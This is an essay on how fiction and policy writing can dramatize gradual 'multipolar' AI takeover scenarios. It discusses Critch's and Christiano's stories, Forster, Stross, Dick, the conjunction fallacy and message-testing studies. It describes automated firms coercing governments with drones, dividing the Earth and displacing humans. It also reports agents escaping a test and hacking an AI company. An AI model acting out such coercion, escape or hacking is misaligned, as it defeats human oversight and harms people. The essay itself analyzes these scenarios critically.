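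Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, four at a time, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best and messages about human extinction did worst. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that present harms also worried readers more than future catastrophes did in experiments with more than 10,000 people. A multipolar failure story therefore has one advantage, since it can begin with a layoff, which readers already fear. The hard part is getting from the layoff to the loss of drinking water without inventing a villain.

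### Slow violence and the serious novel

Environmental writers faced the problem of dramatizing gradual harm before writers on AI did. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon writes about "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight", such as the effects of toxic waste or a changing climate. This violence gets less news coverage than explosions do, and the people who suffer it are often poor and far from the cameras. Nixon admires Indra Sinha's novel *Animal's People*, which is set in an Indian city years after a chemical disaster like the one at Bhopal. The poison has twisted the narrator's spine so badly that he walks on all fours, so the delayed harm is visible whenever he appears.

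The novelist Amitav Ghosh asks in *The Great Derangement* (2016) why serious fiction so rarely deals with climate change. He was once caught in a tornado in Delhi, where tornadoes are almost unknown, and he never managed to put it in a novel because no reader would have believed it. He argues that the realistic novel developed around ordinary days and probable events. This is a problem only for the end of the Production Web story, because its early stages are ordinary enough for a realistic novel.

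Ghosh's other complaint, about John Updike's review of *Cities of Salt*, fits better. The book, by Abdelrahman Munif, is about how the discovery of oil transforms a desert kingdom. Updike thought it wasn't much like a novel, because it concerned people in the mass and lacked one individual's moral adventure. Ghosh replies that plenty of earlier fiction was about people in the mass, and that novelists gave this up at about the time they most needed it. Updike's objection would also apply to Critch's story, in which competition steadily changes a whole economy.

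### What the violent endings add

The most vivid passages in the published stories involve force. In version 1d of the Production Web, a news site announces that one of the automated organisations has persuaded every nuclear power to disarm. Critch adds that "lethal autonomous drones" visit some of the leaders "to encourage their compliance". Soon afterwards, three of the organisations divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. A film director would start with these two scenes, which are also the ones that look most like a takeover.

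Neither the drones nor the treaty is necessary to story 1d. By then the organisations are rich enough to buy the disarmament deal, since they already give away yachts to keep homeowners quiet. Instead of agreeing on cones, each could build factories until it ran into its neighbour's. The story would still end with no oxygen, and a sceptic would find it harder to say that some machines had simply gone rogue.

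Christiano's ending is harder to repair. People who try to intervene "are stopped or killed", but he doesn't say by whom. He also doesn't say who seizes the data centres or disrupts the communications, so the story has violence but no character who commits it. The narrator talks about "my financial advisor" and "my factory" early on, but after that speaks only as "we". This suits a story about people losing control of events, but it leaves no individual for the reader to worry about when the killing starts.

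Christiano could drop the killings if nobody noticed the failure, or if the false alarms already in his plot had left people too used to them to act on a real one. But the society he describes repairs every fault it finds, so a single engineer who found this one might start to repair it, and the story needs something to stop her. In version 1a, the companies' "well-defended" facilities serve the same purpose, which raises the question of who is defending them, and against whom.

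### Other ways to tell it

A writer could follow one person through version 1a, which mentions "concerned and overwhelmed" board members but never introduces one. Suppose a director asks her company's automated chief executive whether it serves people or only keeps them happy, and gets an excellent answer that she has no way to check. She proposes requiring a person to approve every large contract, and loses the vote. The scene works, but a reader will conclude that the company needed better directors.

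The writer can correct this by telling the story a second time, with her winning the vote. Her company then loses orders to faster rivals, as in Grey and Segerie's version, and is sold for parts within two years. The steelworks goes to a competitor without such a rule. Two chapters like these would illustrate Critch's point about interchangeable actors better than a definition, though the writer would still be choosing both endings.

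E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) follows a mother and son who live in separate underground rooms on opposite sides of the world. A vast Machine brings them food, music and conversation. Its attendants each understand their own part, but nobody understands the whole. Late in the story, the music develops a gasp and the bathwater begins to stink. The mother complains to a committee, but she gets used to each fault. These domestic scenes are a good model for writing about gradual harm because readers notice the decline before the characters do. But Forster still uses force to create excitement, as when the son escapes to the surface and long white worms from the Machine's repair system drag him back. The story also isn't multipolar, because one Machine runs everything.

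Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) comes closer to dramatizing this kind of failure. It follows three generations of one family while companies that run themselves, and the minds that descend from them, take apart the inner planets to build computers. People can't take part in the new economy without giving up most of what makes them human. The family gives readers somebody to follow through decades of change, but the main characters have to be unusually clever and lucky to survive, so readers see little of the people who aren't.

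In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac", the survivors try to fight back by piling up tungsten, a scarce metal, where two rival factory networks will both find it. The factories go to war over it, and the survivors lose their supplies. At the end they find a damaged factory shooting out capsules of tiny machines, which start to build new factories. Dick gets plenty of action from this even though the factories seek only raw materials, because the people do the plotting. He also gets a good joke from the complaint form, because paperwork lets him show what a machine can and can't process without having to give it a personality.

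The Citrini story is told entirely as a memo. Its fictional author looks back from 2028, so readers know from the start that things went badly and can concentrate on how. As a financial analyst, the author can blame interest rates and mortgages without sounding evasive. But looking back may also make the outcome seem more likely to readers, even though nothing in the memo has happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people thought a historical episode had been more likely to end as it did if they already knew the ending.

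Accounts can tell a story with even less help. These are invented figures for one steel company:

| Year | Steel for cars, homes and appliances (thousand tonnes) | Steel for automated factories (thousand tonnes) | Contracts the board reviewed | Dividend per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 40 | $1.00 |
| 4 | 950 | 600 | 12 | $1.40 |
| 7 | 800 | 2,400 | 2 | $1.90 |
| 10 | 300 | 9,000 | 0 | Deferred |

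Shareholders have no reason to complain until year 7, and in year 4 the company even makes more steel for ordinary buyers than before. The table has no villain, and few people would want to watch a drama based on it. An accountant could look for the same pattern in a real company, but nobody can do that with cone-shaped sectors.

### Detail makes a story seem likelier

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the same break in relations. But the average estimate was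 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

An invasion gives the diplomats a reason to leave, which makes the sequence easier to imagine, and drones at a president's door do the same for version 1d. A reader might give the version with drones a 3% chance and the general claim that automated firms will push people aside a 1% chance. She may have learned something from the story if she had never thought of that route, but then she should raise her estimate for the general claim to at least 3% too, since the drones are only one way for it to come true.

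Detail makes a story easier to check. Critch's housing project employs 100,000 carpenters, which he says is almost 10% of all the carpenters in the world. That implies a world total of just over a million, but the United States alone has close to that many. Correcting this mistake wouldn't affect the plot, which depends on whether companies can grow without human customers. Critch gives no figures for that. A writer who can include only a few details should use them on that step.

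### The case for a dull account

Perhaps nobody should dramatize these stories at all. Trippenbach and colleagues think that Hollywood spectacle has left audiences associating AI takeover with superhero villains. Policy based on a film plot may also address the wrong danger. An off switch is an obvious answer to one runaway machine, but it is little use to a country that gets its food from the companies it wants to switch off. A flowchart or a table of sales at least directs officials to the right step.

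Some evidence suggests that plain argument can persuade people. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford reviews two studies in which chatbots changed people's political views, and says evidence and argument were the crucial ingredient in both. People may not need to believe in a catastrophe to support safety measures. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members turned a dial to show how they felt about messages on AI. In the first round, they supported six safety measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

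The same focus groups are also the best argument against relying on dull accounts. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, but these did not convince conservatives. AI Impacts likewise found that an appeal to expert opinion did worse than any other argument in its poll. Engagious then replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Many listeners were horrified, and the danger now sounded real to them instead of like guesswork. Some mentioned *Terminator*. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, and the groups were small and not part of a controlled trial, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

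The story that persuaded them, about machines breaking out, was both dramatic and true. Multipolar failure has no incident as alarming as that. Its real examples are small and hard to dramatize, like the German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software. But an official can look up the prices, and she doesn't have to believe that anyone meant to harm drivers.
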